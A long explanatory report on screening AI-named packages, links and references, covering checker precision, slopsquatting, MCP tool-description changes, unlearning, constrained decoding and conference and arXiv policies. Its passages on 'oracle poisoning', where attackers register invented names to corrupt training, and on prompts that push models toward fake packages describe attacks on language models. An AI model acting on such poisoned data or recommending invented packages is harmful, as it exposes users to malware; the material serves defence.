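These cases make waiting look more effective than it is, because they are attacks that somebody caught quickly. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used on most Linux systems, first appeared in a release of 24 February 2024, and an engineer exposed it on 29 March, so a week's wait would have ended almost four weeks too early. An attacker who knows that users wait seven days can also write malware that stays inactive for longer.

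Waiting also relies on somebody else checking new packages. If every user had waited in March, no crash would have alerted FutureSearch that morning. But registries and security companies scan new packages without waiting for ordinary users, and trusted reporters triggered the telnyx quarantine, so the problem is smaller than it seems. Waiting still works better alongside active scanning than as a replacement for it.

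Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, which has offered a waiting period since July 2025. By the end of April 2026, 135 had turned it on, most often for seven days. Of the 75 that did so purely for security, 43 were responding to a warning from an automated checker. No project abandoned it entirely, so these early adopters, at least, seem to have found the delay tolerable.

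Security fixes need an exception to the waiting period, and Dependabot and Renovate make one by default when an update repairs a known vulnerability. This is sensible when attackers are already using the flaw, but it gives outsiders the least time to examine the most urgent releases. An overseer can scan such a release before installing it, which takes seconds or minutes instead of days.

### Checking again

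Pins and waiting periods don't cover live web pages, remote tools or the standing of a paper, so somebody has to check these again. In the MCP registry, Bharti found that re-auditing the 5 percent of servers with the most past changes would catch only about 20 percent of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, or about 10 percent when new arrivals are included. Past changes do predict future ones, but only 5 percent of servers had any earlier description change.

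Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description, rechecking the description as soon as its hash changes, and rescanning the whole registry periodically. In the last month of the study, this would have meant about 39 fresh checks a day for a registry of nearly 19,000 servers. An automated screen could easily handle that many, but it would still check only the descriptions.

The developer Simon Willison argues that MCP clients should show users a tool's description at the start and warn them if it changes. Because so many rewrites are harmless, people may soon approve the warnings without reading them. Kraishan suggests requiring the user's consent for a move to a new host, which would interrupt people far less often than a warning about every edited sentence.

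An alert about a changed target can reach only people who are known to have a pointer to it. After the March attack, LiteLLM distributed scripts that search automated build logs for the two bad versions, so that companies could find out whether they had installed them. Companies that had kept no logs could not use the scripts. The same problem arises with an AI system's answer that somebody copied into a document last year. Unless the overseer kept a list of the packages, links and papers the answer named, nobody will know to check them when one goes bad.

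## Deciding what to block when the checks make mistakes

An overseer has to act on these checks even though some of their results are wrong. When bad targets are rare, even a checker that catches nearly all of them can produce mostly false alarms.

### How often a flag is right

A checker's precision is the share of its flags that are right. It depends on the recall $r$, the false positive rate $f$ and the prevalence $p$, which is the share of all targets that are bad:

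$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

The fraction is the number of bad targets the checker flags divided by the total number it flags, including good targets flagged by mistake.

Badalova and Mayr tested five reference checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified every reference by hand and found 33 problematic. The last column below applies each tool's error rates to a prevalence of 0.27 percent, Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025.

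| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Flags that were right | Flags right at 0.27% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% | 0.5% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% | 0.5% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% | 0.6% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% | 0.3% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% | 0.5% |

Just under half of RefChecker's flags were right in the test. At the lower prevalence, 27 of every 10,000 references would be bad. RefChecker would catch 26 of them but also flag about 5,057 good references, so about one flag in 200 would be right. At five minutes per flag, a reviewer would spend about 16 hours, on average, to find one bad reference.

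RefChecker caught far more bad references than HalluCiteChecker, but their precision is almost the same. At a given prevalence, precision depends only on the ratio of recall to false positive rate, which is about 2 for both. HalRef flagged 73 percent of the bad references and 75 percent of the good ones, so its flags were no better than chance in this test.

RefChecker would be more useful for clearing references. If 0.27 percent of references are bad, the chance that a given reference is bad falls from one in 370 to about one in 6,000 once RefChecker accepts it. This estimate is based on a single bad reference that RefChecker missed, so the real risk could be several times higher.

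The test has other limits. Badalova and Mayr chose documents that contained hallucinated references, and one document supplied 26 of the 33 problematic references. The test included only 71 good references, so RefChecker's actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 62 percent. Even at 39 percent, its precision would be below 1 percent.

The definition of a problem matters more. Badalova and Mayr counted wrong authors, faulty DOIs and errors in publication status as problems, while the 0.27 percent covers only titles that don't exist. If 5 percent of references had a problem in the wider sense, about 9 percent of RefChecker's flags would be right. But for someone looking only for invented works, some of the 32 catches would also be false alarms.

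A larger test also found wide differences between checkers. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) gave language models real and false references, and made many of the false ones by altering real ones. Without lookups, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48 percent of the false references and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the real ones. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91 percent and wrongly flagged 15 percent. If 2 percent of references were false, as Kim and colleagues assume, 16 percent of Gemini's flags and 11 percent of Claude's would be right. If only 0.27 percent were false, those shares would fall to 2.5 and 1.6 percent.

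Error rates can also change after measurement. Between May and September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7's false positive rate in this test rose from 7 to 15 percent, although the researchers used the same model name, prompt and settings. Rewording the prompt moved some models' rates by 10 to 37 percentage points.

A test on known fakes alone measures recall but not precision, so a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a trial of this kind, which ran a checker on the 100 invented NeurIPS references that GPTZero published. Kim and colleagues found small models that nearly did flag everything, marking more than 95 percent of all the references they were given.

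### An audit that found mostly its own errors

In January 2026, an audit of 50 survey papers about language models reported that 17 percent of their citations could not be traced. A reader's question prompted İlter, who had run the audit, to recheck the result and withdraw it in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). None of the 939 citations that the audit had flagged was fabricated. Of these, 652 led to the cited work, and 208 matched no reference and were probably scraps of tables, captions and broken lines.

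The program had read the citations from PDF files, where a lost space could join a DOI to the words after it. The combined string didn't resolve, so the program counted the reference as a phantom. It had also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers.

İlter then read the references from the authors' source files and found 13 fabrications among the 9,012 references that could be checked, or 0.14 percent. Nine of the 13 were in the papers that the first program had failed to read.

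The second audit still needed a lot of manual work. Its automatic search produced 49 candidates, five of which were fabricated. The other eight fabrications resembled real works closely enough to count as partial matches, and İlter found them only by reviewing 326 references. Thirteen of those 326 were fabricated, a precision of 4 percent. *Testing Our Foundations* reports a similar yield, with 30 confirmed hallucinations among 464 candidates.

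Eleven of the 13 fabricated references İlter reports were in two papers, where about 2 percent of the references were fabricated. A reviewer who confirms one fake should look harder at the rest of that paper, because its share of fabricated references is probably well above average.

### Adding a second check

Suppose a checker catches 90 percent of bad references and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones. If 0.27 percent of all references are bad, 4.6 percent of the references it flags are bad. A second checker with the same error rates can be added, so that a reference is blocked only if both checkers flag it. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the bad references and wrongly flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of the good ones. The share of flagged references that are bad then rises to 47 percent.

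If the second checker queries the same database, it will fail to find the same real works. In the worst case, it repeats every false alarm and precision does not improve. If it repeats half of them, precision is about 8 percent.

Many reference checkers search some of the same databases. According to Badalova and Mayr, CheckIfExist searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and RefChecker searches all three plus two computing databases. Both tools can easily flag a real book chapter that is missing from the shared databases. HalluCiteChecker has no database in common with CheckIfExist, but its three are strongest in computing and physics, so it would miss much of the work in other fields. Two tools that read the same PDF can also make the same extraction error.

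A better second check uses different evidence, such as the journal's own table of contents. Agreement between sources is weak evidence when they share their data, as with lists of suspect journals.

The rule for combining results also matters. Kim and colleagues searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for the title of each reference in their main test set and compared several rules.

| Rule | False references caught | Real references flagged |
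|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 84% | 73% |
| Flag if most databases lack it | 42% | 20% |
| Flag if all three lack it | 25% | 5% |

The strictest rule misses most false references because many have a real title with the wrong authors or venue. Kim and colleagues' program, bibtex-updater, also flags a reference when a database record contradicts it. It caught 82 percent of false references and wrongly flagged 5 percent of real ones. They developed the program alongside the test, so these figures are a best case.

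Language models with access to databases tended to follow the worst of these rules, which was to flag a reference after the first failed search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 13 percent of real references when it relied on memory and 43 percent when it could call bibtex-updater.

### What to do with "unknown"

Failing to find a work is strong evidence against it only if the database would probably contain it. An invented work is almost never in the database, so if the database covers a share $c$ of the real works of that kind, a failed search multiplies the odds that the work is invented by about

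$$\frac{1}{1-c}.$$

For English-language medical papers, $c$ might be 99 percent. A failed search then multiplies the odds by 100 and raises the probability from 0.27 percent to 21 percent. If the database covers only 40 percent of the works in some other language, a failed search multiplies the odds by 1.7 and raises the probability to 0.45 percent.

Translated titles can also cause false flags. ICLR's software flagged a real paper because the authors had translated its title into English. The checker should search for the original title, or ask the author for it, before treating the work as suspect.

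New works are also hard to check, because databases can take weeks or months to add a preprint. Language models have a similar gap for works published after their training ends. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41 percent of real papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76 percent of those from 2024 and 2025. When Kim and colleagues told it to answer "uncertain" about papers it couldn't recall, it did so for 94 percent of the newer references but also for 53 percent of the older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, answering "uncertain" for 49 percent of the newer references and 9 percent of the older ones.

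For a new package, absence from a list of known malware is only weak evidence of safety.

Unlike other packages, a private package is normally absent from the public registry, and the warning sign is a public package with the same name.

Kim and colleagues' results show that an "unknown" result can be weak evidence that a reference is false. Bibtex-updater could not classify 154 of 1,119 references, which by their figures included about 17 percent of the false ones and 10 percent of the real ones. Counting every unknown as false raised recall from 82 to 99 percent but also raised the false positive rate from 5 to 14 percent.

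Sending unclear references to a slower check gave better results. Bibtex-updater settled 882 references and passed the other 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could run further searches. When references Claude left undecided were counted as flagged, the two tools together caught 99 percent of the false references and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the real ones. These figures are again a best case, but it is sensible to reserve the slower check for unclear references.

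### Turning signals into a probability

Hillah and colleagues designed their package detector to give a probability instead of a yes or no. It starts with an estimate for each signal:

| Signal | Starting probability that the package is hallucinated or an impostor |
|---|---|
| Name missing from PyPI, but one edit away from a real package | 0.99 |
| Name missing from PyPI | 0.98 |
| Lookup failed | 0.50 |
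| Recent package with a thin registry record | 0.25 to 0.40 |

Reviewers' decisions change the 0.98 score more slowly than the scores for thin records, because it is weighted as 100 past cases instead of ten. Twenty false alarms would lower it only to 0.82.

The researchers tested the detector on 1,734 pieces of code from six models, of which 244 used a package that didn't exist. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 percent of the packages it scores at 0.30 turn out to be bad. Among flagged cases, the average gap between the detector's probability and the actual share of bad packages was 0.016 when it used only registry lookups and 0.029 when it also used the registry record.

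They also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for bad, 0 for good). The score was about 0.022. A detector that always gave the average rate of 14 percent would score about 0.12.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers decided whether a package was hallucinated by looking it up in PyPI, and the detector relies on the same lookup. The test therefore mostly compares one PyPI lookup with another. It also counted all ten flags for packages with thin records as false alarms, so it can't show whether the scores behind those flags are accurate.

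On ordinary tasks, a simple lookup first produced 24 flags, all false alarms for the import names cv2 and dateutil. Adding a table of 15 common import names removed these false alarms.

The score also doesn't measure danger. A missing name gets 0.98, although trying to install it today would fail. A registered package that might contain malware gets 0.30, so an overseer who reviewed the highest scores first would start with the less urgent cases.

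### Choosing a response

Let $q$ be the probability that a target is bad once the checks are done, $M$ the harm of letting a bad target through, $F$ the cost of blocking a good one and $R$ the cost of having a person look. On average, letting the target through costs $qM$ and blocking it costs $(1-q)F$. If the person always gets it right, sending the case to them is the cheapest choice when

$$\frac{R}{M} < q < 1-\frac{R}{F}.$$

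Suppose checking a doubtful reference takes a person 5 minutes, a false reference in print wastes 100 minutes of other people's time, and wrongly rejecting the paper wastes 5,000 minutes of its authors' time. The person should then check the reference if the probability that it is false is between 5 and 99.9 percent, and reject the paper without checking only if the probability is higher. At PubMed Central's prevalence of false references, a reference flagged by RefChecker has a 0.5 percent chance of being false, which is too low to justify the check without further evidence.

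Suppose that, for an automatic install, a review takes 10 minutes, a needless block wastes an hour and stolen passwords cause 1,000 hours of work. A person should then review a package if the chance that it is malicious is between about 0.02 and 83 percent, and the installation should wait until they finish. These figures are invented, but the contrast would hold even if they changed a lot.

Hillah and colleagues give an example policy of reviewing packages that score above 0.20 and blocking those that score above 0.90. In this model, the review threshold makes sense only if missing a bad package is five times as bad as doing a review. That threshold is far too high for software that could steal passwords.

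An overseer can also warn the user or ask for evidence.

| Response | If the target is good | If the target is bad | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn and continue | Small distraction | The user may ignore it | Mistakes that are cheap to correct |
| Ask for evidence | A few minutes' work | The claim usually fails | The author or agent should have the target at hand |
| Send to a person | Delay and reviewer time | The reviewer will probably catch it | Unclear cases with real consequences |
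| Block | Lost work, or a false accusation | No harm from this target | Near-certainty, or severe and permanent harm |

Warnings work only while people read them, and RefChecker would put one on about half of all genuine references. *Testing Our Foundations* recommends tools that explain each flag and send it to the authors before review. An author can act more quickly on "this title exists, but under different authors" than on "suspicious reference", which leaves them to find the problem.

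Asking for evidence puts the work on whoever supplied the pointer. An author can send a copy of the paper, and a coding agent can link to the page in the project's official instructions that names the package. The overseer still has to open what they send, because a model that invented a reference can also invent a link to support it.

Conferences have been cautious about blocking. ICLR had people check every flag and let authors appeal a rejection. ACL rejected the accepted papers in which experts had confirmed an invented reference, and later required those papers to go through the normal resubmission process. Kim and colleagues point out that a flag is an accusation against a named author, so they recommend treating it as a reason for a person to investigate.

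A warning is nearly useless for an automatic install because the code may run before anyone reads the warning. The installation should stop when a check returns "unknown" as well as "bad", even though this will delay some good new packages. A doubtful footnote can usually stay in a draft with a query beside it. A doubtful footnote in a clinical guideline needs stricter treatment, because doctors may act on it before anyone publishes a correction.

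## Where to put the check: training, generation, delivery or installation

A check on an automatic installation has to finish before the code runs. The last chance to check is at installation, but developers can act earlier by training the model to name fewer bad targets, restricting what it can write, or filtering its answer before anyone sees it.

| Where the check acts | What it can see | Main cost | What it misses |
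|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Sample answers, and their targets at that time | Retraining, and sometimes weaker coding | Anything registered or changed later |
| Generation | Each name as the model writes it, and a list of real names | A short delay, and control over the model | Malware under a listed name |
| Delivery | The finished answer and the live target | Lookup time and false alarms | Changes after the user receives the answer |
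| Installation | The exact files about to run | Blocked or delayed work | Approved packages that turn out to be bad |

### What ratings reward

Developers train models partly on ratings from people or AI judges, and this training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters see only the text, an invented package with an apt name can score higher than a real one with an awkward name.

A common form of this training limits how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer $y$ is

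$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the rating and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its old behaviour. Suppose a model recommends an invented package and a real one equally often, raters give them 7 and 6, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of the invented package by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the model now recommends it 88 percent of the time. If the raters had seen the installation fail and given it 2, the odds would have fallen to about 1 in 3,000.

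OpenAI's WebGPT, from 2021, was an early attempt to show raters the evidence behind an answer. The model searched the web and collected quotations, which raters read beside its answer. They preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators 56 percent of the time. DeepMind's GopherCite followed in 2022 and could quote only text that appeared word for word in a retrieved page. Raters judged its answers both plausible and supported by the quotation for 80 percent of factual questions and 67 percent of questions that needed an explanation. Raters no longer had to find the evidence, but the model selected the passages they saw, and a quotation from an unreliable page can support a false claim.

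SelfCite, a 2025 method by Chuang and colleagues, replaces the rater with a calculation. The model answers a question about a long document and cites particular sentences. A program then measures how probable the same answer is when the model sees only those sentences, and when it sees everything else:

$$\text{reward} = \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{cited text only}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{document without it})$$

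An irrelevant citation scores badly because the answer is more probable without it. The method improved a standard measure of citation quality by up to 5.3 points. It can't verify that the document is genuine, and it gives a weak signal when the model would have answered the same way from memory.

### Teaching a model which names exist

Training on package names doesn't need raters, because a program can look up each name. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, used this for unlearning, which means training a model to stop producing something. Their program asks the model programming questions and compares the packages it names with a saved copy of PyPI's list. It then trains the model on its own answers by minimising

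$$L = 1.00\,L_{\text{valid}} + 1.25\,L_{\text{invented}} + 1.00\,L_{\text{other}}$$

The first term makes registered names more likely, and the second makes unregistered ones less likely. The third keeps the surrounding text close to the model's earlier behaviour, and without it the model's coding deteriorated severely. When the model stops inventing names in response to a question, it rewords the question and training continues.

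In a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of invented names fell from 21.2 to 2.6 percent, and coding scores rose slightly. In a 16-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 27.8 to 6.1 percent, but the average coding score dropped from 77.4 to 73.2. The test questions were rewordings of the 20 training tasks, so it isn't clear how well this works on unfamiliar tasks.

Anyone who registers an invented package name can corrupt the training. If the name is on PyPI when the developer saves the list, the program labels it valid and trains the model to recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and warn that nothing in the process would reveal it. Churilov found that strangers registered only about 1 percent of invented names within six months, but an attacker would pick the ones that models repeat most. Even a placeholder registered to protect people would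 be wrongly labeled valid.

Model editing changes a small part of a model instead of retraining all of it. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called BOUND, which finds the five components that most affect whether the model favours invented package names over real ones, then trains small additions to them on 50 questions. This takes under two minutes on average and adds a 731-kilobyte file.

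BOUND counts a package as valid only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. A name an attacker registers later therefore still counts as invented. This protection may not carry over to the next model, whose cutoff could fall after the registration.

| Task | Invented names before editing | After editing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending packages, questions used in editing | 44.6% | 9.0% | 79.9% |
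| Recommending packages, other questions | 44.2% | 15.3% | 65.4% |
| Writing install commands | 33.4% | 22.0% | 34.0% |
| Writing code | 26.2% | 22.8% | 12.8% |

These are averages for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The starting rates are high because the researchers chose questions that usually led the model to invent something. The benefit shrinks as the task differs more from the one used in editing, and it is smallest for writing code, which is probably what most users want.

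A low rate of invented packages can also mean that a model has stopped naming packages. After Llama 3.1 was edited with an older method called ROME, its install commands contained no invented packages, but no real ones either.

### Allowing only registered names

Whoever runs a model can rule out unregistered package names altogether. A model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and software can forbid a token before the model selects it. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to control Python install commands.

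Their software first turns PyPI's list of 706,618 names into an automaton, a map of every permitted spelling, character by character. While the model writes, a parser watches for "pip install" in a block of code and ignores everything else. When the command appears, the software works out the set $A$ of tokens that could still lead to a registered name. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

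$$p_{\text{new}}(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \quad \text{for } v \in A$$

The model can finish a package name only when the characters so far spell a registered name. The process then starts again for the next package in the command.

In tests on five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, this reduced the share of invented names from 3.3–8.4 percent to zero. Answers took 0.06 to 0.58 seconds longer.

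PackMonitor guarantees that a package name is on the list, but not that the package is safe. If an attacker registers an invented name and the operator then updates the list, PackMonitor will allow it. Keeping an old list blocks malicious packages registered since the last update, but also blocks new genuine ones.

The package may also be the wrong one. Google's Protocol Buffers library is registered as protobuf, but a model asked for it may start to write google-protobuf, which isn't registered. Many registered names begin with "google-", so the software blocks only the ending, and the model may complete the name of some other Google package. That package would install and run, whereas an attempt to install google-protobuf would have failed harmlessly.

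The researchers did not measure how often the substitutes suited the task. Coding scores were exactly the same with and without PackMonitor, but the test asks for short functions that seldom need an install command, so the software probably never intervened. PackMonitor also doesn't cover import statements or the files where projects list their dependencies.

### Retrieval and other defences compared

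Retrieval gives the model real package names before it answers. A program searches package descriptions for matches to the request and adds a few to the prompt, though the model can ignore them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) compares retrieval with six other defences on eight open models and four programming languages. It also tests prompts that tell the model to install a package that doesn't exist. The table gives the average share of invented names across the 32 combinations of model and language.

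| Defence | How it works | Ordinary prompts | Prompts naming a fake package |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary random sampling | 29.7% | 73% |
| Greedy decoding | Always takes the most probable token | 25.6% | 75% |
| Nudging | A second model steps in when the first is unsure | 26.5% | 74% |
| Contrastive decoding | Favours tokens that a stronger model prefers to a weaker one | 29.8% | 75% |
| DoLa | Compares early and late layers of one model | 38.0% | 85% |
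| Active layer contrast | Applies DoLa only at uncertain points | 33.8% | 81% |
| Self-Refine | The model criticises and revises its answer | 25.6% | 60% |
| Retrieval | Adds real package names to the prompt | 18.1% | 59% |

Retrieval had the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations on ordinary prompts, but in JavaScript it raised the average rate from 23.4 to 36.1 percent, perhaps because of a fault in the search index or its settings. Anyone who adopted it because of the overall average would have made their JavaScript answers worse.

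Greedy decoding adds almost no overhead, and Djire and colleagues found that it gave the best balance between reducing invented names and keeping recommendations useful. It also makes a model repeat its answers, which could help an attacker predict the names it still invents.

When the prompt contained a fake name, the methods that only change how the model picks tokens didn't help. Seeing the name makes the model more likely to repeat it, and these methods never check whether it exists. Retrieval and Self-Refine did better, but more than half of the names were still invented. The comparison didn't include PackMonitor, which by design would have blocked unregistered names in Python install commands.

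The models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, so a leading model would probably have much lower rates. Even with a better model, retrieval remains vulnerable because publishers write their own package descriptions, and an attacker can write one that matches a common request.

### Filtering links before delivery

The application that displays an answer can check its links, whichever model wrote them. It extracts each address, looks up the domain's registration and reputation, and removes the link or shows it as plain text if it finds a problem. A stricter filter allows only addresses that the model's search tool returned during the conversation. This blocks invented addresses, but also correct ones that the model learned in training. The filter would still allow a fraudulent page that came up in the search, like the fake Wells Fargo login that Perplexity listed.

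A linked page can change between delivery and the user's click. Microsoft's Safe Links sends each click on an email link through a server that checks the address again. An AI application could do the same, but its provider would then have a record of what people open. The protection also ends if the user copies the original address into another document.

### Approved lists, mirrors and reserved names

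A company can configure its machines to request packages from an internal server, or mirror, instead of from PyPI or npm. Some mirrors fetch any package requested and keep a copy, so they would deliver a slopsquatted package on the first request. Others serve only packages on an approved list. They block a package with an invented name even if an attacker has registered it, whether a person or an agent typed the install command.

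The company also has to block direct access to the public registry, because an install command can name a different source. Adding the internal server as a second source for pip isn't enough, because pip by default takes the highest version it finds in either place, which makes dependency confusion possible.

An approved list is least disruptive for routine work, most of which uses a modest number of popular packages. It gets in the way on unusual tasks, where models also tend to invent package names. Suppose a company's programmers and agents request 20 unlisted packages a week, 15 of them genuine, and each review takes an hour. A reviewer then spends half the week on requests while work that needs the 15 genuine packages waits. The burden could be larger, because a new package often brings in others that also need review. An agent that can't install a package may also copy its code from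 a website, which bypasses the list.

Somebody has to maintain the list by removing packages that turn bad and admitting security fixes. A large company can employ a team to do this, while a small one may depend on a vendor or a Linux distribution, whose maintainers select packages for all its users. These maintainers can also be fooled, as in 2024, when Debian's testing version included a backdoored release of XZ Utils, which Debian had distributed for years. Approving only exact versions limits this risk, but somebody still has to judge each update.

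Registries can protect everyone at once by refusing risky names. npm rejects a new name that differs from an existing one only in punctuation, and PyPI rejects some names that look too similar to an existing project's. Neither rule would have stopped react-codeshift, which isn't a close copy of any package name.

A registry could also reserve names that models often invent. Reserving the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented would be easy, but most invented names aren't shared so widely. Churilov notes that 81 percent of the distinct names in the 2024 study came from a single model. Reserving every name in that study would make more than 200,000 names unavailable to developers, and new models would invent others. The registry should return "not found" for any name it reserves, because a placeholder would pass the existence checks used in unlearning and PackMonitor.

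### When conferences check references

A fabricated reference does little harm until somebody reads or copies it, so publishers can check later than a package manager can. EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, chose to screen papers at submission in 2026. GPTZero, which supplies the software, said it would check every reference in every paper and that senior committee members would verify the flags. EMNLP may reject a paper with any "unverifiable" reference and bar its authors from the 2026 and 2027 conferences. This standard is broad because some real works are also hard to verify. ICLR also rejects papers with hallucinated references without further review and treats such references as a breach of its ethics code.

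ACL's 2026 programme chairs ran their large check after acceptance. They used software to check the camera-ready papers, the final versions for publication, and experts confirmed that more than 100 of them cited works that don't exist. ACL explains that the papers were about to appear and no longer had to be anonymous. The chairs rejected the papers with invented references, whether a person or a model had invented them. Sakai and colleagues found the same problem in more than 100 papers accepted at EMNLP the year before.

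Checking after acceptance means checking fewer papers, but by then reviewers have spent time on papers that the conference will reject. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers and accepts 2,500, and 2 percent of each group contain an invented reference. Suppose also that only one in ten flagged papers has an invented reference, as at ACL, and that a person needs 15 minutes to check each flagged paper. Checking every submission takes 500 hours, and checking only accepted papers takes 125. But the early check finds 200 papers with invented references, which saves 2,400 hours of reviewing if each paper would have taken 12 hours to review. A final check is still useful because authors can add references after submission.

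### arXiv's ban

In May 2026 arXiv's computer science chair, Thomas Dietterich, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. In the announcement, reproduced by FlowingData (2026), he argues that when there is clear evidence of this, "we can't trust anything in the paper". After the ban, arXiv will post an author's work only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it. Tay notes that Dietterich announced this on X, not on a formal arXiv page, but also explained it in an interview with Nature.

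arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence". CERN Courier (2026) gives examples such as citations to papers that don't exist and a model's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. The high standard protects authors from faulty software, which matters because the tools that Badalova and Mayr tested flagged so many genuine references. It also makes enforcement slow. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the ban but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale.

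arXiv's moderators are volunteers, and Gault (2026) reports that they are struggling to keep up. According to Avasthi (2026), arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, twice as many as two years earlier. In October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, with rejected papers counting towards the limit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts October's total at 42,000. The total might have been higher still without the cap, but moderators had no fewer papers to check.

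### Whether making authors liable catches more fakes

Holding authors liable could improve detection because they can check references with less effort than anyone else. They should already have the cited papers, they know which references a model supplied, and they can usually settle a false alarm in a minute. If the threat of a ban makes them run a checker before submitting, they will find fakes that no moderator would have looked for.

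How strong this incentive is depends on the chance of getting caught. Let $q$ be the chance that a paper contains a fake reference, $d$ the chance that arXiv detects it, $S$ the cost of a ban to the author and $c$ the cost of checking. An author who thinks only of their own time will check if

$$q\,d\,S > c.$$

Checking 40 references at three minutes each takes two hours. Suppose the chance of a fake is 5 percent, arXiv detects one fake in five, and the author considers a ban as bad as losing 200 hours of work. The expected loss from not checking is 0.05 × 0.2 × 200 = 2 hours, the same as the time checking takes, so checking is barely worthwhile. If arXiv detected four in five, the expected loss would be eight hours. Liability therefore works better when somebody also checks the papers. It has little effect on an author who wrongly believes their references are all real, because that author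 sees no risk.

The opposing view is that liability can only deter fake references, because it doesn't help moderators recognise them. It may also discourage authors who find one after posting from reporting it. Jim Miller, an economist quoted in Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, thinks the offence deserves something like a speeding ticket, because relying on a chatbot for references doesn't make someone a failed or deceptive scholar.

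Authors can also avoid a ban by replacing each fake reference with any real paper on the subject. *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* suggests that many citations are perfunctory. If so, a ban could produce reference lists that pass every lookup but support the text no better than before.

*人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制* (岳, 2026) reports that one Chinese engineering journal counts it as forgery when authors list many works they haven't read, or misrepresent a real source to support an argument. The journal bans all the authors for three to five years or permanently, and may inform their employers. Editors can prove misrepresentation by opening the source, but it is much harder to prove that somebody hasn't read a paper.

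Experience so far suggests that rules are weak without systematic checks. ACL already required authors to verify every reference and enforced the rule during review, yet many accepted papers still broke it. Rejecting those papers may make later authors more careful. The large audits of published papers end before arXiv's ban, so they can't show whether it has worked. A better test would be to apply the same checks to submissions from before and after May 2026, and to open a sample of the cited papers to see whether authors had merely swapped fake references for irrelevant ones.
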